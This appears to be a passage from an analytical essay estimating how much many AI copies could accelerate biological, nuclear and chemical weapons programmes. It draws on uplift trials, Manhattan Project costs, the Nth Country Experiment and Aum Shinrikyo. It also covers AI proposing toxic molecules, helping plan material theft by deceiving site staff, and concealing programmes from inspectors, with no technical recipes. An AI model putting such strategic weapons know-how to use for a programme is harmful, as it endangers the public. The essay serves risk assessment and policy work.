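The direct evidence comes from written plans. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024, AI raised the accuracy of answers about creating biological threats by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 points for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully workable.

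These results don't prove that experts always gain more from AI. On the computer tasks that Zhang, Knight and colleagues set, novices gained enough from AI to outperform experts who didn't have it, and an expert who already knows most of the answers has less room to improve. In a real project, the gain depends on which obstacle remains. A beginner with excellent advice still lacks practice, but a skilled team with its own laboratory may lack ideas, knowledge from neighbouring fields or time to read the literature, all of which AI copies can supply.

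This makes extra copies more useful to a state programme than to a lone beginner. Even for a state programme, the speed-up depends on how much of the work is thinking. If a skilled team spends 30% of a project on planning and analysis and the rest on experiments, unlimited copies could make it at most 1.4 times as fast. To speed it up further, the copies would have to reduce the number of experiments or the number that fail. GPT-5's work with Ginkgo suggests that AI can choose useful experiments, but nobody has compared thousands of instances with one in the same laboratory.

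No one appears to have published a trial of how much AI helps experts in a wet lab. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The Active Site trial, which tested novices, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

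## How far does it speed up nuclear and chemical weapons programmes?

Nuclear and chemical weapons both depend on materials that are hard to make in quantity, so a programme needs factories as well as research. Historians have good figures on how the first nuclear programme divided its money and people between factories and research, but the evidence on chemical weapons is thinner.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

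The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or $30 billion in 2012 prices. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, lists the spending by site:

| What the money paid for | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium plants and services at Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Plutonium plant at Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
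| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Bomb design at Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and back-up plants | $64 million | 3% |

The workforce was even more lopsided. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak, and at most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

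Suppose that Los Alamos and the other research accounted for all the thinking in the Manhattan Project, and that each part of the project took a share of the time equal to its share of the cost. By Amdahl's law, the project would then have been less than 1.1 times as fast even if the thinking had taken no time. This limit is too low, because engineers also had to design the plants. If their work made up a tenth of the cost of Oak Ridge and Hanford, the limit would rise to about 1.2.

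Cost is only a rough guide to time, but other countries' experience supports the same conclusion. Soviet spies obtained much of the American design work, which is roughly what a state would get from AI copies that designed a weapon for free. Even so, Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the first Soviet bomb, compared with roughly half a million on the American ones. Wellerstein also argues that German scientists' understanding was not far behind during the war, but Germany never came close to industrial production. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

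### Building several routes at once

The project is also the clearest historical case of parallel effort on a weapon. It built a plutonium plant at Hanford for $390 million and three uranium plants, each using a different process, for $512 million, $478 million and $16 million. It spent another $27 million on plants for a back-up material that it hardly used during the war. Together, these plants took three-quarters of the budget. Pursuing the other routes alongside plutonium added about $1 billion.

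In return, the project didn't have to wait for one route to fail before starting the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route takes two years to build and has a 50% chance of working. Building three at once gives an 88% chance that at least one works after two years. Trying them in turn costs less if an early one works, but it could take six years to reach the same 88%. Nobody knows how many months the real project saved this way.

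AI copies could plan ten routes as quickly as one, but somebody would still have to pay for ten sets of plants and find people to build them. The Manhattan Project had almost unlimited wartime priority, yet construction at its two main sites took about a year to reach full strength. Between 17% and 20% of construction workers left in an average month, and the project made more than 600,000 hires by the end of 1946. A thousand extra AI instances could start work within minutes and would not need replacing, but they would have added only to the smallest part of the workforce.

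### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how hard it would be for a country without access to secrets to design one. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to produce a credible weapon design using only published sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the next year. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give away an answer.

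The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years, mostly part-time, for a total of three person-years. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, reports the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. A Livermore weapons designer told the physicists that their design would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

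Nobody built the weapon, and government reviewers removed so much from the published report that outsiders can't check the judgement. The same designer also put the physicists in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. But unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, these physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research.

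The report estimated that plants to make the material would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred staff. In one year, those staff would do at least a hundred times as much work as the whole design had taken.

This matters for AI copies because a finished design is useless until the material exists. Suppose design takes three years, and producing the material takes six, including a year and a half of engineering before construction can start:

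| Work that AI finishes almost instantly | Production waits for the design | Both go on at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 6 years |
| Weapon design | 6 years | 6 years |
| Weapon design and plant engineering | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |

A well-run programme would design the weapon while producing the material, so faster weapon design alone would save it no time. Extra copies would add even less than the table suggests, because a single agent working day and night at the physicists' pace would finish the three person-years of work (about 6,000 hours) in a little over eight months. A thousand copies might finish in a day, but the design would then wait longer for the material. Copies could save time on plant engineering, which is on the critical path, but even there the programme in the example gets only 1.33 times as fast.

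A terrorist group that can't build such plants would have to steal the material. VCDNP (2025), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, says such a group might be able to build a crude device from public information, and describes access to material as the main bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, agrees in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which is based on its workshops with nuclear experts. It warns that AI could help a group plan a theft by piecing together scattered information about a site or by deceiving its staff. Many copies could piece that information together quickly, but the group would still have to get past the guards. The Forum calls its findings preliminary, partly because so much of the relevant information is secret.

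### Proposing chemicals and making them

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who develop drug-discovery software, showed that a program for designing medicines could search for poisonous molecules instead. It proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

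The exercise was done entirely on a computer, so the 40,000 molecules were predictions. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) replied that almost all of them were very likely to be useless in practice. No model could reliably judge whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make, and a weapon has to meet many requirements besides being poisonous. He also saw little reason for anyone to want new agents, since the existing ones are deadly enough.

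A thousand computers working in parallel could have produced the list in about 22 seconds, but a programme with 40,000 untested candidates needs a way to tell which ones are practical, not more candidates. Here the objection has weakened since 2022. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, finds that AI tools are speeding up the search for workable ways to make chemicals. It warns that misuse could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals, but doesn't estimate by how much.

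### Aum Shinrikyo's factory

Aum Shinrikyo, the group whose biological attacks had failed, had a known nerve agent to copy, so producing it was the harder problem. The group released the agent in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). It had built a factory to make far more, but the factory never reached its planned output. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the group's programme as a complex engineering effort.

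*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with the group's former leaders. Danzig concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, whereas in chemistry, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

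AI advice may help more with chemistry than it did with the novices' laboratory work in biology if more of what a person needs to know can be written down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that hands-on experience matters less than experts assume, and cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. This is only one case, and people who tried and failed are less likely to become known. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but according to an article in TIME, AI companies' safety testing concentrates on lone terrorists with viruses and neglects chemical weapons, which involve entirely different steps.

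Many AI copies might have helped Aum Shinrikyo most with scaling up production. The group had chemists but little industrial experience, and a team of agents could have looked for faults in its plans. People would still have had to build the factory, repair it and survive its accidents without attracting attention. The automated laboratories that concern the OPCW's advisers could take over some of the skilled handling, but they are still most common in advanced research, and one that makes small samples could not replace a factory.

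### Where many copies could still help

The most detailed recent assessment is *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study funded by a US defence agency. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons experts, and found possible uses for AI at every stage from research to delivery, including finding suppliers, running plants more efficiently and simulating designs. But they sum up the effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility" and on chemical weapons as "Incremental Gains, Not a Revolution". They expect capable states to gain most, because they have their own data, experts and facilities.

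These are expert opinions rather than measurements, and they concern AI in general rather than the number of copies. Bajema and Zarka also assume that AI needs a lot of relevant data, which is scarce or secret in this field. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because AI has since proved new theorems. It still partly holds for factories, because an agent can check a proof on a computer but not how a new plant will behave.

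Governments may have better evidence that they can't publish. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the US nuclear security agency tested successive Claude models on top-secret computers. The tests led to a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, but the article gives no estimate of how much time the models could save a weapons programme.

As in biology, copies could run many simulated tests at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, says that AI could automate parts of nuclear weapons research where a lot of data has accumulated. The participants thought this less risky than using AI to advise leaders in a crisis, though they were not asked how much faster the research would go. The countries with most of that data already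 have nuclear weapons, and a new programme would have much less data to check its simulations against.

Cheaper production would speed up a weapons programme more than faster design would. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* forecasts that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. At that price, a state could afford to build several production routes at once, as the Manhattan Project did. But the forecast is for a whole economy with better factories, which would require more than just running more AI copies.

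Copies could also help a state hide its programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI and new manufacturing methods could make secret programmes smaller and harder to spot. They model a race between tools for concealment and tools for detection, and calculate the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected over ten years:

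| Concealment tools double in | Attempts stay at today's rate | More states try as the odds improve | More states try, but detection improves greatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies rather than a prediction. Its highest figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts could become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection, a number they chose because it seemed plausible. The model also measures whether a programme escapes notice, not how soon it produces a weapon. Even in the fastest scenario, they limit how much AI can help, because "material throughput and physics impose hard stops".

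Secrecy can matter as much as speed, since a programme that nobody notices can take ten years. But agents that search for suppliers have to place real orders at some point. If each order had a 1% chance of alerting the authorities, a programme that needed 100 orders would have a 63% chance of alerting them at least once. Inspectors can also use many AI instances to go through satellite images and trade records that no human staff could read in full. Allison and Herzog note that inspectors usually adopt new tools in bursts after a crisis, while commercial AI improves all the time. In their model, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade.
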